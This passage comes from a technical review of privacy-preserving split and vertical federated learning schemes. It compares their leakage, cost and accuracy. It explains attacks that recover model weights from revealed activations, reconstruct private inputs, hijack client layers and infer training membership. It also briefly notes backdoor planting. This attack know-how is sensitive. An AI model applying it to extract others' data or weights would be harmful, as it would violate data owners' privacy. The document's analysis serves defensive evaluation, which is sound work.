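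The network reached 90.36% accuracy with an early cut, so the masks were probably small compared with the activations and hid little. Large masks should have made the network fail. Suppose an activation is 2 and the first share is a random 1,000, which makes the second −998. Applying ReLU to each share gives 1,000 and 0, which add up to 1,000 instead of 2, so the result is almost entirely mask.

Batbaatar and Yoon also fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical language model, to answer questions about research abstracts. With LoRA, the secure mode reached 82.60%, compared with 81.07% for training on pooled data. They attribute the difference to variation between runs. Because transformers contain softmax and other nonlinear functions, Batbaatar and Yoon do not present this as exact secure training. LoRA reduces the number of weights the clients must synchronise, but it does not make the frozen nonlinear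 layers easier to compute on shares.

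## What the revealed activations and gradients give away

Secret sharing protects a value only until the parties open it. Anyone who sees the opened values can keep them and analyse them long after training ends, so what those values reveal limits how private a partly shared network can be.

The table shows what each party can read around the shared part of the network. "Own" means a company knows only the portion belonging to its own features.

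| Scheme and party | Input | Output | Gradient for the output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNN, server | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SPNN, bank or retailer | Own | No | Yes | Own |
| BlindFL, bank | Own | Yes | Yes | No |
| BlindFL, retailer | Own | No | No | No |
| SplitHappens, client | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SplitHappens, either server | No | No | No | No |
| VMask, retailer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
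| VMask, bank | No | Last layer only | Last layer only | No |
| PriFFT, client | Yes | No | No | No |
| PriFFT, server | No | No | No | Yes |

The row for the SplitHappens servers assumes that the client uses a fresh mask every time. PriFFT's server also learns the average weight gradient over all clients. A party that reads a layer's output can try to work out the input, or the weights if it also reads the input.

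### Solving for the hidden weights

In VMask, the retailer reads the input and output of every shared layer. Tan and colleagues write the layer as C = WAᵀ, where A has one row per customer and one column for each of the n₁ inputs. The retailer knows A and C and wants to find W.

Suppose the layer has two inputs and one output. A customer with inputs 1 and 2 gets the output 8, so w₁ + 2w₂ = 8. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. A second customer with inputs 3 and 1 gets the output 9, so 3w₁ + w₂ = 9. Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 fit both equations. In general, the retailer can solve for W once it has n₁ customers whose inputs are linearly independent, meaning no customer's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'.

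Other papers make the same point about other systems. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which describes a protocol for protecting a model owner's weights, uses these equations to explain why the party running the model must not see a hidden layer's plain input and output. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) raises the problem for networks with a few encrypted layers.

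Tan and colleagues argue that the attack should fail if a batch has fewer than n₁ customers, because the batch does not supply enough equations. They say the next batch does not help because the weights have changed by then.

The first condition holds for some of Tan and colleagues' layers. On TabMNIST, each party has 392 of the 784 pixel columns and a batch has 128 examples, so the first layer is safe against an attacker with a single batch. But the standard LeNet5 has fully connected layers with 120 and 84 inputs. If they used these sizes, one batch could be enough to solve for either layer.

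The second reason fails because the retailer can calculate how the weights changed. It reads the gradient dC for the layer's output, and the weight gradient is G = dC·A. If W₀ is the starting value and η the learning rate, then after t batches

C_t + η(G₀ + … + G_{t−1})A_tᵀ = W₀A_tᵀ.

The retailer knows everything on the left, so each batch adds equations for the same unknown W₀. In the example, suppose the update after the first customer lowers the weights by 0.5 and 1. The second customer's output is then 6.5 instead of 9. The retailer adds back 3·0.5 + 1·1 = 2.5 to get 9, which restores the original equation.

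Four batches would therefore supply 512 equations for the 392 unknown weights of each output unit, and one pass through TabMNIST has 469 batches. The equations would not determine the weights of pixels that are always blank, but those weights never affect the output. The bank's noise does not prevent the recovery, because W₀ already includes it. The retailer would recover the noisy weights, which are the ones the joint model uses.

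VMask's published algorithm also reveals the gradient for the layer's input, which gives the retailer a second set of equations. Solving them takes only as many examples as the layer has outputs, provided the gradients are varied enough. A small batch therefore does not protect a layer with many inputs and few outputs.

Tan and colleagues did not test either attack. In practice, rounding would cause some error, and nearly dependent inputs would magnify it. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) discusses this numerical problem in an attack on transformers whose activations are revealed in shuffled order. The attacker aligns the shuffled activations, then solves a linear system for each layer. The recovered weights are in a different order from the originals but work equally well.

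### Convolutions and tokens

Convolutional layers are easier to solve because they slide one small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole picture. Every position gives another equation for the same weights. For a picture h pixels wide and a kernel n pixels wide, Tan and colleagues state that the layer is safe if

n > (h + 2p + s)/(s + 1),

where p is the padding added at each edge and s is the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time. The following values are calculated from this formula for common layers; the paper does not report them.

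| Kernel width | Picture width | Padding | Stride | Width needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 1 | more than 17.5 |
| 3 | 16 (half a picture) | 1 | 1 | more than 9.5 |
| 5 | 28 | 0 | 1 | more than 14.5 |
| 7 | 32 | 3 | 2 | more than 13.3 |

VGG13 and ResNet18, two of the networks in the VMask experiments, fall far short of the paper's own condition because they consist mostly of 3-by-3 kernels. The appendices do not address this.

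The formula covers only one picture and one input channel. A batch contains many pictures, which helps the attacker, but deep layers also have more weights. With 512 input channels, a 3-by-3 filter has 4,608 weights. If each picture has shrunk to 4 by 4 positions at that layer, a batch of 128 gives only 2,048 equations, so the retailer would need at least three batches.

In transformers, even a batch of a few texts can give many equations, because every token (a word or part of a word) gives one. DistilBERT's attention layers have 768 inputs and process each token separately. Tan and colleagues train with six texts at a time, which would give 768 equations if each text had 128 tokens, but they do not state the length of their texts. Many film reviews would be long enough even after the parties divide them. With short questions such as those in TREC, the retailer would have to combine dozens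 of batches, out of about 900 in each epoch.

Mazzone and colleagues recommend hiding at least two consecutive layers, so that a nonlinear function lies between the known input and the known output, which makes the equations much harder to solve. VMask instead favours non-adjacent layers, and it reveals the output of each shared layer even when the next layer is also shared. Keeping that intermediate output hidden would remove this weakness, but the companies would have to compute ReLU on shares.

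### Reconstructing the input

A server that receives activations can search for an input that would produce them. Shabbir and colleagues give the general form of this attack as minimising

L(f_c(x̃), z) + λR(x̃),

where x̃ is the guessed input, f_c the client's layers and z the activations the server received. L measures the mismatch between the two sets of activations, R penalises implausible inputs such as very noisy pictures, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The attacker begins with an arbitrary guess and improves it step by step, much as training improves weights.

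The server usually doesn't know the client's weights, but the UnSplit attack needs only the architecture. It alternates between improving estimates of the weights and of the input. Other attacks described by Liu and colleagues train a stand-in for the client's layers on similar data, then train a second network to reconstruct inputs from activations.

Weight gradients can reveal an input even more directly. For a single customer, the gradient for a weight is the input multiplied by the gradient for the layer's output. The gradient for the bias, a constant added to the layer's output, is the output gradient alone. If the input is 5 and the output gradient is 0.2, the weight gradient is 1.0 and the bias gradient is 0.2, so dividing the first by the second gives 5. Mazzone and colleagues use this to show that hiding an activation is pointless if the next layer's gradients are readable. Averaging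 over a batch makes the division less useful because it mixes many customers' gradients.

Language models are also vulnerable because the server often has a copy of the client's pretrained layers. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks that search for tokens whose hidden states match the ones received. One of them, BiSR, also compares gradients, which makes the reconstruction more accurate than using activations alone.

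### Feature-space hijacking

A malicious server can also train the client's layers to become easy to reverse. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, call this feature-space hijacking. The server ignores the agreed task and trains three networks: an encoder that turns public examples into activations, a decoder that turns these activations back into the examples, and a discriminator that learns to tell the encoder's activations from the client's.

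The server then sends the client gradients that make the two kinds of activation harder to tell apart. The client believes it is training for the agreed task, but its layers gradually learn to imitate the server's encoder. Once they do, the server can recover the private data by running the client's activations through its own decoder.

The server needs public data of the same kind as the client's, such as other photographs of faces if the client has those, but it doesn't need to know the client's architecture, its weights or the purpose of the model.

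Hijacking requires an attacker to read the activations and control the gradients. SPNN's server can do both, as can the banks in BlindFL and VMask. In the two-server designs, neither server can read the activations on its own.

An attacker no longer has to break the protocol to get reconstructions about as good as those from hijacking. *LightSplit* (2026) describes SDAR, an attack that achieves this while only observing ordinary training. It trains a simulated client whose activations resemble the real client's.

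### How much a dense first layer hides

The first layer in SPNN and BlindFL is dense, meaning every input affects every output. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a server cannot reconstruct the input to such a layer unless it has prior knowledge of the data.

The proof relies on rotations. Suppose a customer's two features are 3 and 4 and the weights are 1 and 2, so the output is 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. Rotating both pairs by 90 degrees gives features −4 and 3 and weights −2 and 1, and the output is still 8 + 3 = 11. Ordinary gradient descent rotates every later update in the same way. The server would therefore see the same activations throughout training with either version of the data, and could not tell which is real.

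The server can use prior knowledge to work out which version of the data is real. If it knows that neither feature can be negative, it can rule out the rotated version above. Real tables contain many such clues, including whole numbers, yes-or-no columns and typical ranges.

The result also does not rule out a smaller leak. Rotating the data does not change the distances between customers, so a server that recovered the data only up to a rotation would still know exactly which customers have similar features. Fu, Xue and colleagues designed BlindFL partly to prevent this kind of leak.

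Semenov and colleagues tested the protection by attacking clients with dense and convolutional layers. The table gives their results for UnSplit. FID measures how much a set of reconstructed pictures differs from the originals, so a higher number means a less successful attack.

| Data | Client's layers | Task accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Dense | 98.42% | 394 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 98.68% | 261 |
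| Pictures of clothing | Dense | 88.31% | 361 |
| Pictures of clothing | Convolutional | 89.23% | 169 |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer, which uses dense layers | 89.29% | 423 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 93.61% | 455 |

On the first two data sets, the attack did much worse against dense layers than convolutional ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. Hijacking reconstructed pictures from convolutional clients on these data sets but not from dense ones. On CIFAR-10, the dense network lost more than four percentage points of accuracy and its FID was slightly lower, which would mean a better reconstruction. Its pixel error was much higher (1.398, compared with 0.056 for convolutional layers), which would mean a worse one, but Semenov and colleagues consider FID the more reliable measure.

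The attackers in these tests had some prior knowledge. The hijacking server, for example, had public pictures of the same kind, so the theorem does not guarantee that its attack would fail. The attack failed because the server's discriminator did not steer the client's layers successfully, which a better training method might fix.

Attackers with training examples have already had some success against dense layers, such as reconstructing digits from h₁ and the property attack on SPNN. Semenov and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to language, where inputs are discrete tokens.

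### Which exposed layers leak most

Mazzone and colleagues studied attackers who can read some layers' weights and gradients but not others', which they call the gray-box setting. Their system hides layers with homomorphic encryption instead of secret sharing, but it also has to reveal values where a hidden layer meets a plaintext one.

They found the clearest pattern for membership inference. Half of the test records were members, so guessing gives 50%.

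| Data | Attack on the second-to-last layer | Attack on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 55.12% | 90.10% |
| Handwritten digits | 50.81% | 64.49% |

Later layers leaked more because they tend to memorise individual examples, while early layers learn general features. Reading several layers gave the attacker little advantage over reading only the last of them. The paper's headline result, a 17.8-fold reduction in the leak from hiding one layer, is for the digits, where the attacker's lead over guessing fell from 14.5 points to 0.8. The researchers trained on small samples to make their models vulnerable, so models trained on more data would probably leak less.

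This finding matters most for hospitals with different patients. The bank and the retailer already know which customers are in the training data, because they matched their lists before training.

The first layer matters most for reconstructing inputs. Mazzone and colleagues considered three attacks, all of which trace the loss back to the input and so need the first layer's weights. They concluded, without testing it, that hiding this layer blocks all three, but acknowledged that other attacks might get around this defense. Attacks that use activations, such as the one on h₁, do get around it.

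The accuracy of property inference followed no pattern that could guide the choice of which layer to hide. Across four training runs of the same face-recognition network, attacks on the first dense layer ranged in accuracy from 53.19% to 99.88%.

The leaks also appear at different points in training. On the handwritten digits, membership inference did not clearly beat guessing until epoch 90, so Mazzone and colleagues suggest training in plaintext at first and hiding layers later. That would be a bad idea if other attacks are a concern, because the same researchers reconstructed faces after a few epochs, and model completion can become a threat after one.

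### Testing a cut by attacking it

Since no theorem says where it is safe to open activations, designers often choose the place by experiment. Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026), in *PrivaDE*, turn this into an explicit rule. Their system lets a model owner judge how useful a data set would be before buying it, so it makes predictions but does not train the model. It divides the network into three blocks:

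- Block A contains the layers up to the first activation function. The parties compute it with a protocol that withstands cheating, and only the data owner sees the output.
- Block B contains the middle layers. The data owner receives their weights and runs them in plaintext.
- Block C contains the remaining layers. The model owner runs them on the activations from block B.

To decide where block B ends, the parties train a network to reconstruct pictures from the block's output. They compare the reconstructions with the originals by structural similarity, a score based on brightness, contrast and local structure that equals 1 for identical pictures. They accept the cut if the average score is below 0.3, where people supposedly cannot recognise the picture.

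A cut could pass on its average score even if one person's picture were almost fully exposed. For example, if four reconstructions scored 0.1 and a fifth scored 0.95, the average would be 0.27, which would pass. The score may also be a poor measure of what people recognise. Wong and colleagues describe it as calibrated to human perception, but Semenov and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing study in which hand-crafted image scores often disagreed with human judgement. Even if a reconstructed medical scan were unrecognisable, it could still reveal the diagnosis.

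A cut that withstands current attacks may fail against better ones. According to *CausShield* (2026), older attacks often produced poor reconstructions when the cut was deep or the attacker's data differed from the victim's, but the more recent SDAR and URVFL do considerably better. A server that saved activations from an earlier training run could try the new attacks on them.

In *PrivDNN* (2026), the client multiplies intermediate outputs by a random value before the model owner sees them. A network trained to reconstruct pictures succeeded on the original outputs but produced nothing recognisable from the multiplied ones, even when the attacker tried to undo the scaling. This is good evidence that the defence stops the two attacks tested, but it does not prove any limit on what another attacker could learn.

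PrivaDE must also protect block A's weights, because the data owner sees that block's inputs and outputs. Wong and colleagues limit the number of examples the data owner can submit, citing studies in which theft took around 10,000 queries. They also mix the output channels with a secret transformation that can change between runs, so several data owners cannot simply combine their results. The mixing is probably the more important protection, since even one image gives many equations for a convolutional layer's weights.

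### Collusion and cheating

All these attacks become easier when parties collude. In SPNN, if the retailer sent its own term to the server, the server could subtract it from h₁ to get the bank's term.

In VMask's experiments with several attackers, each attacker worked alone. Attackers who pooled their features and bottom models would probably do better.

Hiding the right layer can still make membership inference less accurate. Mazzone and colleagues tested an attacker that controlled two of three training parties. The attack's accuracy was 73.21% when the whole model was in plaintext and 54.17% when only the last layer was encrypted.

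That protection assumes the attacker follows the protocol. Mazzone and colleagues point out that a cheating party could misuse joint decryption to decrypt the hidden layers. Schemes that open shared values face a similar risk. A cheating retailer in VMask could replace a layer's input with a row of zeros containing a single 1, and the opened output would be the layer's weights for the entry set to 1.

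PrivaDE counters cheating with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party show that it computed its block correctly without revealing its secrets. Proving every layer takes a lot of time and memory, so the parties can instead check a random selection of layers and examples, though this may miss some cheating. Even proofs covering every layer would not reduce what the opened activations reveal.

Malicious clients can also recover typical examples of other clients' private data, using an attack that Pasquini and colleagues adapted from federated learning. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, describes other attacks in which clients train on false labels or plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that later triggers a chosen prediction. Such manipulation is hard to detect because the server has no access to the raw data. Secret-sharing the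 activations would make it even harder to detect, since each server would receive only random-looking numbers.

### Leaks from the finished model

Anyone who receives the finished model's weights can run membership inference on its last layer. People who can only query the model can look for differences between its outputs for records it was trained on and records it wasn't.

Differential privacy limits this leak, and Mazzone and colleagues suggest combining it with partial encryption by adding noise only to the exposed layers. Training uses less of the privacy budget when fewer weights are exposed. But if the parties later release the whole model, the guarantee does not cover the layers they trained without noise.

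## Comparing cost and accuracy across schemes

The researchers who built these schemes timed them on different networks, machines and connections, so their running times are not directly comparable. It helps to divide the time into three parts:

time = local computation + bytes / bandwidth + rounds × delay

Delay here means how long the parties wait for each other's messages in one round. The formula gives a slight overestimate, because the parties can often compute on one batch while the messages for another are in transit.

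### The effect of the connection

In the forward pass of the example layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, the two parties exchange 3.2 MB. This takes 0.26 seconds on a 100-megabit link that both directions share and 0.026 seconds on a 1-gigabit link. With a delay of 40 milliseconds per round, the totals without local computation are:

| Rounds | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
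| 1 | 0.30 s | 0.07 s |
| 5 | 0.46 s | 0.23 s |
| 10 | 0.66 s | 0.43 s |

The faster link makes a one-round exchange 4.5 times faster but a ten-round exchange only 1.5 times faster. A company that secret-shares only a matrix product can therefore speed up the exchange by adding bandwidth. If it also computes ReLUs on shares, it gains more by moving the machines closer together to reduce latency.

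The formula also helps explain published times. At 100 megabits per second, Zhou and colleagues measured 37 seconds for one pass of SPNN through the fraud data. With 8-byte shares, the parties would exchange roughly 210 MB, which takes 17 seconds. On the distress data, they would exchange about 64 MB, which takes 5 of the measured 22 seconds. The distress training set fits into a single batch, so there are too few rounds for network delay to explain the rest. Most of the remaining time is probably local computation, including making multiplication triples.

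A slow connection can reduce a secret-sharing scheme's slowdown relative to plaintext split learning, because plaintext training also has to wait for messages. Khan and colleagues ran everything on one desktop computer, where SplitHappens took 171 minutes on handwritten digits and plaintext U-shaped split learning took 1.44 minutes. Over a 100-megabit link with a 40-millisecond delay, the plaintext version would take about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting, because it sends four messages in a row for each batch. SplitHappens sends the same four messages and needs about six more rounds between the servers in the forward pass, so it would take about 204 minutes. The slowdown would fall from 119 times to about 14 times, or to about 21 times if the backward rounds and the delivery of an estimated 72 GB of keys are included.

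Network delay affects VMask differently because the companies open the output of every shared layer. If each shared layer needs six sequential messages per batch, a delay of 40 milliseconds per message adds about 94 seconds per layer to an epoch of ResNet18. Ordinary training needs only two messages per batch, which add 31 seconds per epoch. With ten layers shared, the delay would raise VMask's slowdown per epoch from 23 times to about 28 times.

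### Each scheme against its own plaintext baseline

The table compares each scheme with the plaintext training reported in the same paper. It includes AriaNN, which runs every layer on shares, as a reference. All the schemes assume semi-honest parties, and the last column lists which parties must also not collude.

| Scheme and test | Layers on shares | Time | Traffic | Accuracy change, points | Test system | Must not collude |
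|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNN, fraud | First | 173× | not reported | −1.35 (AUC) | 100 Mbps, hardware unspecified | Companies and server |
| SPNN, distress | First | 431× | not reported | −0.65 (AUC) | Same | Same |
| SplitHappens, MNIST | Servers' layers | 119× | 2.1× | −2.09 | One desktop, no network | The two servers |
| SplitHappens, CIFAR, larger network | Servers' layers | 1,038× | 3.9× | −19.63 | Same | Same |
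| VMask, MLP3 on TabMNIST | Selected | 3.3× | not reported | −0.02 | GPU servers, 836 Mbps | Passive parties |
| VMask, LeNet5 on pictures of clothing | Selected | 5.9× | not reported | −0.35 | Same | Same |
| VMask, VGG13 on CIFAR-100 | Selected | 19× | not reported | −0.02 (top 5) | Same | Same |
| VMask, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Selected | 21× | not reported | −0.10 | Same | Same |
| VMask, DistilBERT on TREC | Selected, first two blocks | 1.8× | not reported | +0.20 | Same | Same |
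| AriaNN, MNIST | All | 827× | 2.0× | −2.35 | One desktop, no network | The two servers |

The traffic ratios leave out keys and most messages between servers, so the true ratios are higher. "Top 5" means a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

The VMask ratios compare the total time to reach a set accuracy, such as 90% for ResNet18, so they depend on both the number of epochs and the time per epoch. For ResNet18, the ratio is 21 for total time, compared with 23 for time per epoch.

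The time ratios differ enormously, but much of the difference comes from the baselines. Dividing the extra time per epoch by the number of training examples gives:

| Test | Plaintext time per example | Extra time per example | Ratio per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMask, DistilBERT | 14.7 ms | 7.3 ms | 1.5× |
| VMask, ResNet18 | 0.28 ms | 6.1 ms | 23× |
| SPNN, distress | 0.02 ms | 8.5 ms | 431× |

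Secret sharing adds between 6 and 9 milliseconds per example in all three cases. DistilBERT's slowdown ratio is small mainly because its plaintext training is slow, and SPNN's is very large because its plaintext network is tiny, so a low ratio does not necessarily mean that a protocol is efficient. The added time is not a fair measure of the protocols either, because the machines and the shared layers differ.

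### Why headline speed-ups mislead

Tan and colleagues report that VMask is up to 60,846 times faster than methods based on cryptography, a figure from their own run of SPNN on VGG13. They also timed BlindFL, ACML and SFA. ACML relies on homomorphic encryption, and SFA combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. The table shows each scheme's total time divided by VMask's, calculated from the rounded times in the paper.

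| Rival | MLP3 | LeNet5 | VGG13 | ResNet18 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNN | 72 | 46,000 | 62,000 | 33,000 | 110 |
| BlindFL | 410,000 | 380 | 510 | 270 | 10,000 |
| ACML | 410 | 120 | 540 | 7.4 | 30 |
| SFA | 260 | 66 | 250 | 3.2 | 16 |

VMask is from 3 to several hundred thousand times faster than the other schemes, depending on the scheme and the network. The largest value, for BlindFL on MLP3, is suspicious. It implies that BlindFL needs 30 days for one pass through 60,000 flattened digit images, although it took two and a half hours on LeNet5 with the same number of images of the same size. A much wider first layer in MLP3 could explain part of this gap, but the table may also contain an error.

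The SPNN times on VGG13 must be extrapolations, because the table lists 440 million seconds (about 14 years) for the full run and 112 days for a single epoch.

SPNN is so slow here because the first layer's output is large. In the original fraud test, that layer produced 8 numbers per transaction, while the first layer of a standard VGG13 produces 65,536 per CIFAR picture, counting both companies' halves. If the companies encrypt each number separately, one pass through 50,000 pictures takes about 3.3 billion encryptions. At 112 days per pass, each encryption takes about 3 milliseconds, which is plausible for an encryption library written in Python.

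Tan and colleagues also seem to have timed the slower of SPNN's two versions. They describe the 60,846-fold advantage as being over homomorphic-encryption methods, but SPNN also has a secret-sharing version, which is much faster on good connections like theirs.

Even a fair timing would compare protocols with different purposes, because SPNN protects each company's features and VMask protects the bank's labels. Tan and colleagues did not run their label inference attack against any of the four other protocols in the table, so the comparison does not show how much privacy is gained for the extra time.

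Across the six combinations of network and data that Khan and colleagues tested, SplitHappens trained 3.3 to 7 times faster than AriaNN but 119 to 1,038 times slower than plaintext split learning. The plaintext comparison is more useful for deciding whether to use secret sharing, and the AriaNN comparison is more useful once that decision has been made.

Total times can also make a failed method look fast. Tan and colleagues list 1,100 seconds for LabelDP, which randomly changes some training labels, to train VGG13 on CIFAR-100, only about three times as long as ordinary training. But LabelDP's best model reached 29.19% accuracy, against a target of 85%. The listed time matches 50 epochs at 21 seconds each, so it is probably the length of the whole run.

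### Separating the causes of accuracy loss

A drop from the plaintext accuracy can come from the number format, approximated functions, added noise, separately trained bottom models or the training settings. Some experiments come close to isolating one of these causes:

| Cause | Comparison | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point numbers in linear layers | VMask with every layer shared, against ordinary training | −0.04 to −0.51 |
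| Approximated functions | SecureML against SPNN, fraud and distress | −0.79 and −2.22 (AUC) |
| Separate bottom models | SplitNN against a plaintext joint network, fraud and distress | −1.48 and −3.47 (AUC) |
| Noise in the labels | LabelDP against ordinary training, ResNet18 with 10, 100 and 200 classes | −2.83, −52.89 and −69.05 |

**Number format.** VMask computes nonlinear functions in plaintext, so sharing all its layers mainly tests the effect of fixed-point arithmetic and the small noise that the bank adds to the weights. The table gives the range of average accuracy changes for the five networks. Sharing every layer gave slightly higher accuracy than sharing selected ones for MLP3 and LeNet5, and slightly lower accuracy for the other three. Rounding therefore lowers accuracy by at most about half a point in these tests. The loss can be much larger when the numbers are too short or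 truncation fails, as in the Piranha experiments.

SPNN and SecureML both compute the first layer on secret shares, but SPNN's server applies exact activation functions while SecureML approximates them. These approximations probably cause most of the difference between their scores, although SecureML also rounds in the later layers.

SplitNN's accuracy loss seems to come from dividing the features among separate bottom models, not from dividing the network. In Khan and colleagues' tests, where a single client held every feature, the accuracy of plaintext U-shaped training stayed within one point of an undivided network's in all six cases.

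**Noise.** The damage depends on the task. LabelDP ran with a privacy parameter of ε = 3. In the simplest form of such a method, each label stays correct with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. This is 69% for 10 classes, 17% for 100 and 9% for 200, which explains why accuracy collapsed on the larger tasks. Adding noise to gradients was milder but followed the same pattern. ResNet18 lost 0.16 points with 10 classes, 3.13 with 100 and 8.33 with 200. Noise can also help, as it did when SPNN trained with SGLD on the fraud data.

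Neither rounding nor approximation explains the variation in AriaNN's accuracy losses well. With the smaller of Khan and colleagues' two networks, AriaNN lost 2.35 points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 0.47 on CIFAR. With the larger network, it lost 9.94 points on the digits and 1.08 on CIFAR. If imprecise arithmetic were the cause, accuracy should fall at least as much on CIFAR, the harder task, as on the digits.

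Unstable training is a more likely explanation. For the larger network on digits, the undivided plaintext version reached 99.24% accuracy and the U-shaped version 99.15%, but ordinary plaintext split learning reached only 95.68%. All three should compute the same function and start from comparable weights. Since this setup can produce a gap of about 3.5 points without any secret sharing, small differences between the private schemes are hard to interpret.

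Comparing a scheme with plaintext training of the same design can also miss accuracy lost because of the design itself, such as the loss from freezing the backbone in PriFFT.

### Homomorphic encryption

Encryption is slow when it has to process every example, but it can add little computation when the parties use it only to average weights. *SplitML* (Trivedi, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organisations that want to detect anomalies in computer logs without pooling them. Each client trains its whole network in plaintext. After each epoch, it encrypts the weights of the first two layers and sends them to a server, which averages them under encryption. The later layers stay private and can differ between clients.

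Encrypted averaging took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds of each 25-to-30-second epoch, or about 5%. One-time key creation before training took another 5 to 6 seconds. Collaboration cut the number of epochs needed from six to three, so the clients finished sooner than they would have alone.

These figures can't be compared with the cost of a shared layer. The clients encrypt only two layers, with 64 parameters in total, once per epoch, while the VGG13 test of SPNN would involve billions of encryptions. Trivedi and colleagues also ran all three clients on one laptop with no network between them. SplitML can encrypt so few numbers because each client has all the features of its own examples. The bank and the retailer can't use the same method, because neither has all the features needed to compute a joint first layer in plaintext.

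The protection is also narrower because the encryption hides only the individual updates, much as secure aggregation does. The server combines the clients' partial decryptions and obtains the average weights in plaintext.

### Projections

Another approach is to send less information. In *LightSplit*, a client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix that turns, for example, 4,096 numbers into 128. The server maps the 128 numbers back to 4,096 before running its layers, but cannot recover what the projection discarded. The matrix has orthonormal columns (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). Such projections roughly preserve distances between examples, so pictures of different classes tend to stay apart.

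For 100 epochs of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, compression by a factor of 32 reduces traffic at the cut from 152.6 GB to 4.8 GB. Total traffic falls by a smaller factor because LightSplit uses U-shaped split learning and does not compress the second exchange, between the server and the client's last layers. If the server's output has 512 numbers, as seems likely from the size of the client's last layer, total traffic falls by a factor of about 7.

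According to its abstract, LightSplit keeps more than 95% of the baseline accuracy at up to 32-fold compression. This does not hold for CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell about 7 to 8 percentage points from 59.47%, leaving 86% to 88% of the baseline.

The projection made reconstruction harder but not impossible. At the highest compression, structural similarity between the original images and the SDAR attack's reconstructions fell by 58%. The paper gives no formal privacy guarantee, and the method doesn't address label leakage through gradients. Secret sharing protects much more strongly against a single server but requires far more resources.

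The two methods could be combined. If a client projected its activations before secret-sharing them, the first shared layer would have fewer inputs. The traffic for masking a layer's inputs and weights is proportional to the number of inputs, so a 32-fold projection would cut this traffic by a factor of 32. The projection would still reduce accuracy.

### Dropping the backward messages

Decoupled split learning reduces traffic by not sending gradients back to the client. The client trains its layers with a local loss, for example by adding a small temporary output layer, and the server trains the rest separately. In ordinary plaintext split learning, the gradient at the cut is the same size as the activations, so omitting it halves the traffic at the cut.

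The saving would be smaller with shared layers. Suppose the example layer is the first one on two outside servers. In each step, the client sends 1.6 MB of masked activations, counting both copies. The servers exchange 1.6 MB to mask the weights and about 0.3 MB to mask the output gradient, and return 1.6 MB of gradient shares to the client. Dropping those shares would save about a third of the 5.1 MB total, or a smaller fraction if the servers also compute ReLUs. The servers would still need their own backward pass to train their weights.

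A local loss also requires labels. The client in SplitHappens has them, so it could train this way, and a malicious server could no longer steer the client's layers with false gradients. The retailer in VMask has no labels and depends on gradients from the bank. Even where a local loss is possible, it may reduce accuracy, because the client's layers no longer learn features suited to the later layers.
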